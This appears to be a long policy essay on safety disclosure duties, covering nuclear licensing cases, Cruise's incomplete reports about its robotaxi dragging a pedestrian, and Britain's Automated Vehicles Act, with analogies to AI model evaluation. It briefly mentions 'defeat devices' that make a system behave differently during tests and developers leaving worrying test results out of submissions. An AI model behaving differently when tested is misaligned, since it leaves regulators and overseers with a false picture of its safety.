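
The court treated the exercise results as material because the NRC itself used them, so the court did not have to judge how much a poor exercise should count against a plant.

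As another route, the NRC had let objectors ask it to reopen the hearing if an exercise revealed a fundamental defect in a plan. But it could refuse, and it generally reopened a hearing only for new information that "would clearly mandate a change in result", a much harder test to meet than materiality. Evidence that doubled the chance of a failed evacuation might still not meet it. A later court applied similar reasoning to a challenge to a June 1988 exercise. According to an NRC memorandum, the court accepted that the challenge was late but sent the case back because the agency had not properly considered whether the challenge was material.

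The NRC also argued that hearings on every relevant issue would be slow. The court replied that Congress had already weighed delay against public participation. In 1962 Congress dropped the operating-licence hearing only when nobody requested one. When it later let the NRC issue temporary licences without a prior hearing, it required a hearing afterwards. The court saw nothing to stop the NRC from holding a short supplementary hearing on the exercise alone.

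Finally, the NRC compared the emergency exercises to the technical tests its staff had always carried out after the hearing. American administrative law exempts decisions that rest solely on tests or inspections from formal hearings. The court read this exemption as covering an inspector's judgement of something he has examined himself, such as the condition of an aeroplane. A reactor containment test compares measured leakage with a fixed limit. An emergency exercise has no such limit, and it involves police, firefighters, medical staff and volunteers, whose accounts may conflict. Commissioner Gilinsky, who had voted against the 1982 change, thought a plant's neighbours knew more about some of this than the NRC or FEMA did. Tests of AI systems differ in the same way, since anyone can check a benchmark score against a pass mark, but experts who spend a week trying to make a model misbehave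 have to interpret what they saw.

Judge MacKinnon, dissenting, argued that the court was changing the requirements for a licence, which Congress had left to the NRC. He said the NRC needed only to predict that the emergency plans would work, and the public could already contest the plans. He warned that litigation over exercises could delay a plant by up to two years. The majority answered that appeals did not normally stop the NRC from issuing a licence, and that the NRC could still decide which matters were relevant. For example, it could consider only fundamental flaws in a plan and dismiss complaints about mishaps during the exercise. The NRC could therefore avoid a hearing on a hazard by no longer considering the hazard at all.

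The timing of hearings is an issue again in 2026. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) describes a rule under which hearings will begin soon after the NRC admits a disputed issue, without waiting for its staff to finish their technical review. The NRC hopes to complete most cases in about a year. It has also streamlined the separate hearings that the Act requires for certain licences, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026). A hearing that starts early may finish before the staff have found everything relevant. If the NRC relied on evidence that emerged afterwards, the 1984 ruling suggests that objectors would be entitled to contest it.

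### Earthquakes at Diablo Canyon

Pacific Gas and Electric began building the Diablo Canyon plant in California believing that the nearest significant fault was 18 to 20 miles away. Oil exploration then revealed one within three miles. The NRC examined at length whether the plant could withstand an earthquake. But it refused to consider how an earthquake might complicate the response to a radiation release, for instance by blocking roads or cutting telephone lines. It had decided in 1981, in a case about another California plant, that its emergency planning rule did not require this.

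Much of the evidence already existed. NRC staff had asked PG&E in 1980 to study the problem, and PG&E had commissioned a consultant's report. When PG&E tried to submit the report, the licensing board refused to admit any evidence about earthquakes. It later accepted the report's section on evacuation times, with every reference to earthquakes blacked out. It also refused to let PG&E submit the part of the county's emergency plan that dealt with earthquakes.

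Local residents sued. In the D.C. Circuit's *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1986), the full court upheld the NRC by five votes to four. Judge Bork, for the majority, read the 1984 ruling narrowly. The NRC could not exclude an issue from a hearing if its own rules required it to consider that issue, but the emergency planning rule did not mention earthquakes. Courts at the time accepted an agency's reading of its own rule unless the wording plainly contradicted it. (The Supreme Court narrowed this deference in *Kisor v. Wilkie* in 2019.)

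The NRC still needed a rational basis for leaving earthquakes out, and Bork found one mainly in their rarity. The NRC put the chance of a serious accident at 1 in 100,000 per year. An earthquake of the size that engineers expected during the plant's life would occur at most once in 275 years on average. If the two were independent, the chance that both would happen in the same year during 40 years of operation was

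(1/100,000) × (1/275) × 40 = 1 in 687,500.

Dividing by 52 gave a probability of 1 in 35.75 million for the same week. Bork thought that if the NRC had to hold hearings on such remote dangers, it would have "licensing proceedings that never end and plants that never generate electricity".

Wald, now writing for the four dissenters, replied that this was the wrong probability. The NRC had adopted its planning rule after Three Mile Island on the assumption that a serious accident could happen despite a plant's safeguards. Planners therefore need to know how likely a complication is once an accident has occurred. Multiplying by the small chance of the accident makes every complication look negligible, as figures from the two opinions show:

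| Complication | Frequency | Chance in the week after an accident | Chance of sharing a week with an accident in 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense fog | 88 times a year | over 80% | about 1 in 3,000 |
| Magnitude 5 earthquake, from evidence Wald cited | 45 in 50 years | 1.7% | 1 in 144,000 |
| Earthquake of any size, as Bork estimated | once in 50 years | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 6.5 million |
| Severe flood | once in 100 years | 1 in 5,200 | 1 in 13 million |
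| Earthquake expected during the plant's life | once in 275 years | 1 in 14,300 | 1 in 35.75 million |

The two middle estimates for earthquakes are hard to reconcile. Bork's came from a list of four earthquakes near San Luis Obispo over about 200 years, and Wald's may cover a wider area. Neither shows how strong an earthquake would have to be to disrupt an evacuation, because the board had excluded all evidence on that question.

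Wald was right about which probability matters, but her measure gives the NRC some support, because fog is far more likely than a damaging earthquake to complicate an evacuation. Bork also compared their frequencies directly. The flood is harder for the NRC to explain, because PG&E's evacuation study had considered a once-in-a-century flood, which is less than three times as frequent as the earthquake that the NRC ignored. Bork's general answer was that any cutoff will separate similar events. Wald objected that the NRC had never said what its cutoff was.

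Both calculations also leave out earthquakes that cause the accident. The majority put that risk at practically zero because the NRC had found the plant's design strong enough, and the residents had not challenged this finding on appeal. But even a small risk of an earthquake causing an accident can be larger than the risk of the two coinciding by chance. Suppose that the once-in-275-years earthquake had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a serious accident. About 0.4% of serious accidents would then start with such an earthquake, roughly 50 times the chance that one would happen to strike in the week after an accident. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, the share would be about 27%. These inputs are invented, but they show that the exclusion depended heavily on confidence in the design. The NRC had suspended the plant's first licence in 1981 because of design errors, and engineers and other professionals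 spent more than two million hours on the reanalysis and repairs.

The NRC also justified leaving earthquakes out on the grounds that the emergency plans already allowed for fog, storms and heavy rain, and included radios, helicopters and boats in case telephones failed or roads closed. Bork thought it common sense that these would help after an earthquake too. They probably would, but Wald pointed out that nobody could compare the disruption from an earthquake with that from fog while the board refused evidence about earthquakes.

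In 1984 the court ruled that the NRC could not consider the exercise results without letting the public contest them. At Diablo Canyon, it did not require the NRC to consider the complicating effects of earthquakes in detail, even though this was a more complete exclusion. A right to a hearing on the issues an agency considers gives objectors little help when the agency declines to consider an issue. Wald noted that the 1984 opinion had left courts free to review whether such a refusal was arbitrary. The majority did so but gave the NRC a great deal of latitude.

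The residents also wanted the court to read transcripts of a closed meeting in which the commissioners had discussed the exclusion. Bork refused because the residents had no independent evidence of bad faith. He compared the meeting to judges' private deliberations, which would be less frank if outsiders could read them. Judge Mikva, who cast the fifth vote for the NRC, thought this test was too strict because it would open transcripts only to people who already had enough evidence not to need them. He would have let a judge inspect transcripts privately if the record and other evidence strongly supported an allegation of bad faith, but he agreed that the residents had not shown this. The dissenters did not decide the question, so neither view had a majority.

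The NRC later considered amending its rules to cover earthquakes but decided against it. NRC's *Issue 88 Earthquakes and Emergency Planning* says that public comments had suggested no further cost-effective measures, and it also cites the 1986 ruling. As in the Waymo case, though, the court had found only that the policy was lawful.

### How an omission became a false statement

The Virginia Electric and Power Company (VEPCO) did not report to the regulator evidence of a geological fault at the site of its North Anna plant in Virginia. Environmental Law Reporter's *VEPCO at Fault* (1975) recounts that a licensing board found the company responsible for 12 false statements between 1968 and 1973 and fined it $60,000. On review, the NRC upheld seven of the 12 findings and set the penalty at $32,500.

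The Atomic Energy Act allows the NRC to fine a company or revoke its licence for "any material false statement" in an application. Everyone in the case agreed that VEPCO had believed its statements and had not meant to deceive. The company argued that the NRC had misread the Act.

The NRC has to decide whether a plant will adequately protect the public, and it reasoned that it can do that only with true and full information. An application that describes the ground under a reactor but leaves out a fault can mislead a reviewer even if every sentence is accurate. The NRC therefore held that silence on issues of major importance to licensing could be a false statement. It also held that the company could be penalized even if it did not know a statement was false, and that information was material if "a reasonable staff member should consider" it in doing his job. The Fourth Circuit upheld this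 interpretation and the penalty in *Virginia Electric and Power Company v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978).

The fault did not prevent the plant from operating. Environmental Law Reporter's *North Anna Envtl. Coalition v. NRC* (1976) summarises a related ruling, which upheld the agency's finding that the fault was inactive and required no design changes. The omission was still material, because under the NRC's test a fact is material if a reviewer should examine it, even if it would not change the final decision. This rule is sensible because, if only decisive facts counted, a company could judge for itself that a fault was harmless and not disclose it.

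The NRC did not treat every mistake as a false statement. It cleared VEPCO on two charges about a consultant's opinion because the consultant sincerely held it and had investigated properly. The court added that nothing suggested the NRC would excuse an insincere opinion, or a false statement disguised as an opinion. An environmental group complained that the penalty was too mild, but the court considered it reasonable because VEPCO had not intended to deceive anyone.

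The NRC continued to treat omissions this way. When a congressman asked about its policy in October 1986, the NRC sent him a list of enforcement cases that classified each false statement as written, oral or an omission.

### The present duty: 10 CFR 50.9

In December 1987 the NRC published a rule that states the duty directly, without calling a breach a false statement. NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987), which is section 50.9 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, applies to companies that hold or are seeking a licence. The information they give the NRC, and the records they must keep under the law, the NRC's rules or their licences, must be "complete and accurate in all material respects". This part of the rule does not mention intent.

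A second paragraph of the rule requires a company to notify the NRC within two working days if it identifies something with a significant implication for public health and safety or for national security, even if nobody has asked about it. This does not apply if another rule already requires the company to report the matter. A reviewer can therefore learn about a hazard that its forms do not cover.

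But a company violates this second paragraph only if it has itself identified the information as significant. If its engineers record a worrying measurement without working out what it means, the company may have nothing to report under that paragraph, though the measurement could still make an application incomplete under the first. A company that wanted to avoid bad news would therefore have some reason not to analyse its data, much like the company in Herresthal's model that stops testing early.

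*Completeness and accuracy of information*, in the government's online code (eCFR), sets out a similar NRC rule for site permits and for licences that combine construction and operation. Part 53, the NRC's newer framework for licensing reactors, also includes one. The details of the licensing system may still change, since the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor regulations in September 2026, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*.

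### The tests and their reach

Each ruling supplies a test that someone could apply to a deployment review:

- *Union of Concerned Scientists*: did the regulator rely on this evidence in reaching its decision? If so, and the law gives people a hearing on the decision, they must be able to challenge the evidence there.
- *Mothers for Peace*: if the regulator's rules do not require it to consider a hazard, did it have a rational reason for leaving the hazard out? Rarity can be enough, even if other experts would have drawn the line elsewhere.
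- *Virginia Electric*: should a reasonable reviewer consider this information? If so, the applicant must supply it, and its good faith is no defence.

None of these rulings binds an AI regulator. *Union of Concerned Scientists* depends on the hearing right in section 189(a) of the Atomic Energy Act, so it does not give a critic the right to a hearing under an AI law that provides for none. The last ruling depends on the same Act's penalties for false statements. The requirement of a rational reason applies more widely, because the Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside arbitrary decisions by federal agencies in general. But it would not apply to a state agency or a foreign regulator, and if a test is voluntary, there might be no decision for a court to review.

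A legislature could adopt the same principles for AI, since Section 50.9 is only two paragraphs long and little of its wording is specific to reactors. Until a legislature or regulator imposes such a duty, an AI developer that leaves a worrying test result out of its submission may not have broken any rule.

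## Cruise: crash reports that left out the dragging of a pedestrian

By October 2023, robotaxi companies in the United States already had to describe their crashes in full. On 2 October, a driverless Cruise car ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet. The next day Cruise's staff briefed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety nationally, and the two California agencies that had let Cruise operate, the DMV and the CPUC. They described the collision to all three agencies but did not mention the dragging.

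### The crash

Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors (GM), hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had dealt with regulators. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent with the CPUC.

At about 9:29 p.m. a woman was crossing against the signal near 5th and Market Streets when a human-driven Nissan hit her at almost 22 mph. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car began braking a quarter of a second before it hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided this collision either.

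The car then stopped, but for less than a tenth of a second. Just before the impact, only the woman's raised leg was in view of its lidar sensors, which detect objects with laser light, and the software wrongly recorded a collision with the side of the car. That made the car try to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in that lane, but a map error kept the software from accepting the spot. The car reached 7.7 mph with the woman underneath before a mismatch in the rotation of its wheels triggered an immediate stop.

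Exponent added that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. So the Nissan's driver was mainly at fault for the first collision, but a defect in Cruise's software caused the dragging. An account that ended at the first stop left out the dragging, which a safety regulator most needed to know about.

### What Cruise knew by the next morning

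A contractor at the scene saw a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved. At 3:45 a.m. Cruise's director of systems integrity posted in the company's chat that the car appeared to have moved with the woman trapped beneath it. By 6:28 a.m. staff had the complete 45-second recording from nine cameras. More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before Cruise briefed any regulator.

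Cruise's managers were preoccupied with news stories that blamed their car for the whole crash. They decided that morning not to correct the company's public statement, which left out the dragging. Staff kept telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the woman, and showing them a video that ended at the impact.

### What Cruise told each agency

Cruise planned to give officials a short overview, play the complete recording and wait for questions. Quinn Emanuel found that staff expected the video to "speak for itself". The director of systems integrity played it from home, over an internet connection that kept failing.

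| Agency | What Cruise told or showed it on 3 October | When it learned the rest |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | 10:30 a.m.: an overview and an interrupted video. 1:40 p.m.: the complete recording. 2:37 p.m.: a written report without the dragging | When its staff watched the recording, by 13 October at the latest |
| DMV and California Highway Patrol | 11:30 a.m.: an overview and a video, whose length is in dispute | From NHTSA, apparently by 10 October; the recording arrived on 13 October |
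| CPUC | About 12:30 p.m.: a phone call that did not cover the dragging | It heard on 11 October that the DMV wanted a longer video; the recording arrived on 19 October |
| San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department | 3:30 p.m.: the complete recording, several times, without interruption | At that meeting |

In an email before the meeting, NHTSA had asked for details of how the car moved "leading to the incident and following impact". While preparing, Cruise's deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", and the team drafted an answer in case someone raised it. At the meeting, the video kept freezing or going blank, and at least two participants recalled that on one attempt the presenter paused it at the collision to take questions and never restarted it. A Cruise lawyer who had attended afterward told a colleague that the video had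 cut out before the car moved again.

NHTSA asks for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details" on its reporting form. The paralegal who drafted Cruise's first written report did not know about the dragging. He sent the draft to a lawyer and the deputy general counsel, who both knew, but nobody discussed adding it. For the update due after ten days, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news about the incident or the pedestrian's condition. One replied that there was none, meaning about her condition, but the paralegal took this as an answer to both questions and reported that there were no updates. Cruise finally described the dragging in a report on 3 November, after GM urged it to.

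Cruise and the DMV still disagree about what officials saw. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video ended when the car first stopped. The Highway Patrol supported the DMV's account, while Cruise insisted it had shown the complete video several times (CalMatters, 2023). Quinn Emanuel thought the evidence favoured Cruise's account of which video it had tried to play, but one of Cruise's own participants agreed with the DMV, and an examination of the presenter's computer did not settle the question. Quinn Emanuel also thought connection problems had probably kept officials from seeing the end. The dispute matters less because both sides agree that Cruise did not tell the DMV about the dragging.

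On 10 October the DMV asked for nine-camera footage that continued well past the collision. Cruise instead prepared a nine-minute video from six cameras, without the lower front views that showed the car's second movement most clearly. At a meeting on 13 October a DMV official reportedly objected that this was not the video they had seen before, and asked for the nine-camera version. Cruise uploaded it the same day. The official's objection suggests that Cruise had shown at least part of the nine-camera recording on 3 October.

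The California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) includes its analyst's declaration that, on their phone call, Cruise's employee described the car as stopping immediately on impact and did not offer any video. The employee told Quinn Emanuel that he had offered it and she had declined, and company messages from 10 October, before the dispute began, support him. He also recalled that she asked mainly about passenger safety and whether anyone had been riding in the car. If he was right, the CPUC's narrow remit affected even the questions it asked after a crash. On 5 October the CPUC gave Cruise 14 days to send information and video, and Cruise took all 14. In its written answer, Cruise mentioned that the car had pulled out of its lane, but not that the woman was underneath.

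### Whether Cruise meant to mislead

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. It concluded that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership and judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Nobody had taken charge of what the company would disclose, and some staff first saw the full recording while presenting it to officials.

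The firm mainly argued that Cruise had sent the recording to NHTSA within hours and shown it to the city, so it would have made little sense to hide the same facts from the DMV. This is good evidence against a plan to conceal the recording, but it doesn't rule out that some employees realised officials had missed the dragging and chose to keep quiet. Two interviewees gave second-hand accounts of a colleague who was relieved that the DMV had not noticed it, and one remembered the phrase "we dodged a bullet".

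The DMV found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The CPUC accused Cruise of misleading it by omission, a violation that does not require intent under CPUC rules. NHTSA asserted that Cruise had known about the dragging when it filed its first two reports. In November 2024, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise had admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation.

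That admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion, at least for the written report. Cruise made the admission in a settlement, so no court tested the evidence, and an intent to "influence" an investigation does not necessarily amount to a cover-up. Still, Cruise accepted the charge only ten months after publishing the firm's report, which had found that intent to mislead was not proven.

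Readers also had reasons to treat the firm's report with caution. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith pointed out that GM was one of the firm's clients and that the report did not cover GM's internal discussions. Some witnesses were unavailable, in part because Cruise had since dismissed nearly a quarter of its staff. Smith also objected to the heavy redactions in Exponent's analysis, which hid even the number of cameras on the car. He thought Cruise had most clearly wronged the public, because at some point its failure to correct its statement had become deliberate.

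Quinn Emanuel also acknowledged that it had not interviewed any of the regulators, so it relied mostly on Cruise's employees and documents, and that it had not examined the safety of the cars. San Francisco's transport agency asked the CPUC to investigate independently. The CPUC declined and relied on the report Cruise had paid for, according to SFist (2024).

### Penalties and new reporting duties

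| Authority | Sanction | Information Cruise had to provide |
|---|---|---|
| DMV, October 2023 | Suspension of the permits for commercial service and driverless testing | Before reinstatement: an analysis of the crash, an explanation of the incomplete disclosure, and everything it had given NHTSA for its investigation |
| CPUC, June 2024 | $112,500 | Reports on collisions in California |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | $1.5 million | A plan for better crash reporting, regular safety reports and quarterly meetings |
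| Federal prosecutors, November 2024 | $500,000 | Annual reports on a new safety compliance programme |

Claims Journal (2024) reported that the CPUC fined Cruise $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which the company withheld information. Cruise had first offered $75,000, and an administrative law judge asked in a ruling why it should not pay the higher amount. The CPUC had also cited a general penalty of up to $100,000 per offence, with each day counted as a separate offence. That could have come to $1.5 million over 15 days, but the general penalty applies only when no other penalty does.

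NHTSA's *Consent Order* imposed the most detailed duties. Every 90 days Cruise had to report how many vehicles it was running and how far they had driven in each postal area. It also had to report its main software updates and known traffic violations, including those for which police had issued no citation, and disclose the safety benchmarks it would need to meet before expanding and those that would make it cut back. The order was to last two years, and NHTSA could extend it for a third. Cruise had meanwhile reviewed its older crash reports and added missing details to four of them.

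Prosecutors agreed to defer the criminal case for three years if Cruise met its obligations. They had brought the case under a general law against falsifying records in federal investigations. A British Act passed in May 2024, by contrast, makes it a specific offence to withhold safety information about automated vehicles.

The three fines total $2,112,500, about a quarter of the $8 million that Cruise paid the injured woman. The suspension had a more immediate effect, taking about 150 robotaxis off San Francisco's streets. Cruise then paused driverless service everywhere and recalled 950 vehicles to correct the software. By January 2025 the company had ceased operating, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), so most of the new reporting duties had little time to produce anything. They also applied only to Cruise, so its omission did not require other robotaxi companies to send NHTSA the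 same reports.

### How misleading the DMV also misled the CPUC

When the CPUC allowed Cruise to expand in August 2023, it left road safety to the DMV. That arrangement could work only if the DMV knew how the cars behaved. In December the CPUC wrote that Cruise had misled the DMV "and, in turn, the Commission". Leaving the dragging out of one briefing had made the DMV's judgement of the cars less reliable, which weakened the CPUC's reason for relying on that judgement instead of making its own.

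The CPUC had tried to guard against this in 2020 by requiring companies to send it every report they had to send the DMV, at the same time. But Cruise read the DMV's rules as requiring a written collision report only for cars on a testing permit, not for cars in commercial service on a deployment permit, such as this one. If Cruise was right, the DMV would have had to rely on a meeting, and the CPUC would have had no report to receive. The CPUC nevertheless treated Cruise's incomplete disclosure to the DMV as a breach of its own reporting rule.

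The link between the permits did help once the DMV knew the facts, because the DMV's suspension also stopped the driverless passenger service while the CPUC investigated. The CPUC announced its own suspension the same day.

### How the omission came to light

NHTSA asked for the recording, and its staff discovered the dragging when they watched it (SFist, 2024). NHTSA then told the DMV about the dragging, and the DMV told the CPUC that a longer video existed. Each agency had received a slightly different account, and comparing the accounts showed that something was missing. But this took days and depended on officials happening to speak to one another.

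City officials knew about the dragging sooner, but none of their agencies could suspend a robotaxi permit. At their meeting on the afternoon of 3 October, they asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath it, and Cruise's staff confirmed that it had. Two months earlier the CPUC had dismissed the city's reports of other incidents as anecdotes. A local politician told Forbes about the dragging, and the magazine published the claim on 6 October, four days before the DMV asked Cruise for the longer footage.

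Several procedures could have shortened the delay:

- **Sending the recording to every regulator at once.** Cruise gave it to NHTSA on 3 October, ten days before the DMV and 16 days before the CPUC. Someone at each agency would still have to watch it to the end.
- **Asking specific questions in writing.** Some of Cruise's staff read NHTSA's request for "post-crash details" as covering only the collision. "Did the vehicle move after first contact, and where was the injured person?" would have been harder to misread.
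- **Setting a short deadline for corrections.** A rule like the nuclear regulator's, which allows two working days, would have required Cruise to tell regulators by 5 October.
- **Requiring senior approval.** Quinn Emanuel recommended that a senior engineer or chief safety officer and a regulatory lawyer approve every crash report. This might have corrected the ten-day report, which no lawyer had reviewed. It is less certain to have corrected the first, since two lawyers who knew about the dragging had received the draft.

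A joint briefing for all the agencies would also have saved time, but if the video had failed, every official might have missed the same few seconds. It would be safer to give each agency the recording and then have them compare what they learned.

### Crash reporting in 2026

NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 is still the main federal rule on reporting crashes of automated vehicles. It applies to manufacturers and operators that NHTSA has named. At the time of Cruise's crash, they had to file a first report within a day, an update on the tenth day, and later updates if they received material new information. NHTSA issued a third amended version on 24 April 2025, which took effect that June. According to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, the agency also announced wider exemptions for vehicles that do not fully meet federal safety standards.

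In 2026 NHTSA sought to extend and modify the reporting requirement. According to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*, companies must report crashes including those in which someone dies or goes to hospital, or an airbag inflates, if the automated system was on at any point in the preceding 30 seconds. The public could comment until 25 June. In *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Consumer Reports told the agency that mandatory reporting remained essential.

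Companies file these reports with NHTSA, so a state agency that wants the same details at the same time needs its own rule or a settlement like the one the CPUC reached with Cruise. The order also covers only crashes, so a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine without hitting anything does not trigger a federal report.

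## Britain's Automated Vehicles Act: a crime to withhold safety information

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a company that is responsible for self-driving vehicles, or applying to be, commits a crime if it gives the government misleading safety information or fails to provide safety information that the rules require. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, whereas the American charge that Cruise admitted involved intent. The Act also creates a review of how the vehicles drive, which is much broader than the review for California's passenger permit. Most of this system is not yet in force.

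### What the authorisation test covers

The transport secretary may authorise a vehicle that passes the Act's "self-driving test". Its designers must intend it to travel autonomously, meaning that equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it ready to step in at once, and it must be capable of doing so safely and legally. Under the Act, a vehicle travels "safely" if it travels "to an acceptably safe standard", and "legally" if the risk of its committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. The test applies to particular places and circumstances, so a car could pass for motorways but not for city streets.

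"Acceptably safe" is vague, so the Act requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles, and the transport secretary cannot authorise any vehicle until one has taken effect. Ministers must write it with the aim that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads in Great Britain will be safer with them than without them. Meeting the first aim doesn't guarantee the second, because cars that drive as safely as careful people could still cause more casualties if they replaced bus journeys.

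The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), published in June, contains a draft of the statement. The draft's ten principles mostly describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and driving predictably. The department decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, partly because British fleets will be too small for some time to show whether a company has met it. The dispute over Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco, which depended on two collisions, suggests the difficulty is real. But an examiner who watches a car give way to a cyclist cannot tell whether it does so 99% or 99.99% of the time.

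Under each authorisation, a company called the "authorised self-driving entity" is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the test. Vehicles that don't need anyone on board to take charge must also have a licensed operator, which detects and deals with problems during the journey. The same company can do both jobs. Authorisation covers how the vehicle drives, and the operator's licence covers the organisation that supervises it, including whether it has enough remote staff.

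### The reverse of California's passenger review

Britain's authorisation test has almost the opposite scope to the CPUC's review of Waymo, which concentrated on passengers. The draft principles cover pedestrians, cyclists and other road users. One principle requires vehicles to interact safely with the emergency services, including by responding to their instructions, so a company whose cars ignored firefighters would struggle to meet it. The principles also call for minimising risk to occupants, but they leave out passengers' wellbeing and hazards such as unfastened seatbelts.

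The Department for Transport argues that other parts of the system should handle these omissions, and it points to operator licensing for problems during a journey. This assumption about exclusions may prove correct, but the department made the argument before ministers had settled the detailed licensing rules, so nobody could yet check it.

The self-driving test also does not assess whether a large fleet would add to congestion. A city can raise that concern when a company seeks a separate permit to carry passengers. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) explains that the government grants these permits but needs the consent of Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, to issue one for London. San Francisco had no such veto over Waymo. The committee wants TfL to have the licensing power itself, because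 consent gives it only one chance to influence the decision.

### Who must provide information, and how investigators can get it

Ministers can make regulations that require companies to collect safety information and share it with the government. The regulations can also require a company to nominate a person to be responsible for the information it provides, and that person must agree to the role.

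Once a company holds an authorisation or a licence, the transport secretary can send it two kinds of notice. An information notice requires the company to provide particular information by a set date, if necessary in a new format. An interview notice requires it to take all reasonable steps to make someone available to answer questions. That person can be anyone who does or has done paid work for the company, including a contractor abroad, and the interview can take place online. Investigators could therefore question the person who drafted a crash report as well as the executive who approved it.

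If a company does not comply with a notice, or the matter is too urgent for one, a magistrate can grant a warrant to enter its premises, search its computers and seize material. The warrant allows one visit within a month. These powers cover only companies that hold or have held an authorisation or licence. A first-time applicant can decline to answer a question, though the government can then reject the application.

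Regulations may also require the police, highway authorities and TfL to report incidents they learn about in their work. The Act does not list fire or ambulance services among these bodies, even though San Francisco's firefighters supplied some of the most important evidence about robotaxis there. Outsiders may see little of what the government collects, since an official who passes it on without legal authority commits an offence.

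### The offences and penalties

| Offence | Who can commit it | Defence | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a notice, or answering it with false information | The company; individuals whom the notice names | The company took all reasonable precautions; an individual had a reasonable excuse for not attending or answering | 2 years |
| Giving the government false or misleading safety information, or failing to provide what the rules or a notice require | A company that holds or is seeking an authorisation or licence | It took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence | 5 years |
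| Destroying, altering or suppressing required safety information | Anyone | None specified, but prosecutors must prove intent to keep accurate information from the government | 5 years |
| Aggravated offence, where someone is killed or seriously injured | Anyone who committed either of the two offences above | The earlier offence no longer had a significant effect on the risk | 14 years |

Courts can impose a fine, a prison sentence or both. The government can also impose a civil penalty on a company, but not for conduct that has already led to a conviction for a safety information offence.

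Information counts as relevant to safety if it would affect "a reasonable observer's assessment" of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. Prosecutors do not have to show that the information would have changed the final decision, as is also the case under the American nuclear regulator's rule.

Companies cannot go to prison, so the Act extends the first two offences to some of the people who run them. Senior managers are guilty if they consented to the company's offence or connived in it. The nominated individual is guilty whenever the company commits the offence, unless they can prove they took all reasonable precautions to prevent it. A court must ignore the company's defence when considering the nominated individual's guilt, so in principle a company with good procedures could be acquitted while the careless person it had nominated was convicted.

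For the aggravated offence, prosecutors must also show that the missing information pointed to a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, that a vehicle driving itself was then in an incident of that kind, and that someone died or was seriously injured as a result. They do not have to show that the government would have refused authorisation if it had known.

### Why the Law Commissions wanted criminal liability

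The offences come from *Automated Vehicles* (2022), a joint report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform. The commissions worried that companies might misreport tests, suppress poor results or install a "defeat device" to make a system behave differently during tests. Existing offences left gaps, particularly where nobody had died. The commissions also wanted to deter companies from compromising safety to get ahead of competitors, and to make up for regulators knowing much less than developers. They thought it unfair that human drivers often went to prison for causing death or serious injury while a company that hid a dangerous fault might face no comparable punishment.

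Of the 73 people and organisations that answered the question on these proposals, 49 agreed, 23 had mixed views and one, the developer Oxbotica, disagreed. Several objections led to changes.

Some critics thought "safety-relevant information" was too vague a basis for a crime. A company unsure what to disclose may send everything, which makes the important results harder to find. The Law Commissions wanted regulators to publish guidance, but kept the general wording because any list in the statute would soon go out of date. They also rejected a continuing duty for companies to report new safety information without being asked. They thought it would be hard to tell when a suspicion had become knowledge, and that regulators might receive the material in no useful order. Instead, they expected regulators to send regular requests that included general questions, such as whether a company knew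 of any other safety concerns.

This compromise reduces over-reporting but can delay reports of safety problems. A company that discovers a fault the day after answering a request might lawfully wait for the next request to disclose it, whereas American nuclear licensing sets a two-day deadline. The Act lets ministers prevent such delays by imposing continuing reporting requirements through regulations.

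Harsh penalties, including prison, could also lead managers to cover up wrongdoing. The Law Commissions accepted this and narrowed managers' liability. Their first proposal would have made directors and similar officers liable for neglect alone. Developers objected that a finance director might know nothing about safety, while the engineers who knew most might not be managers. In the final version, senior managers are liable only if they know about the offence or deliberately ignore it, and only the nominated individual is liable for carelessness.

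The UK government also plans to have inspectors investigate incidents separately, without assigning blame, which should help staff speak openly. When the regulator itself interviews people, prosecutors generally cannot use their answers against them, except in a prosecution for withholding safety information. An engineer who admits hiding a test result could therefore be convicted partly on that admission.

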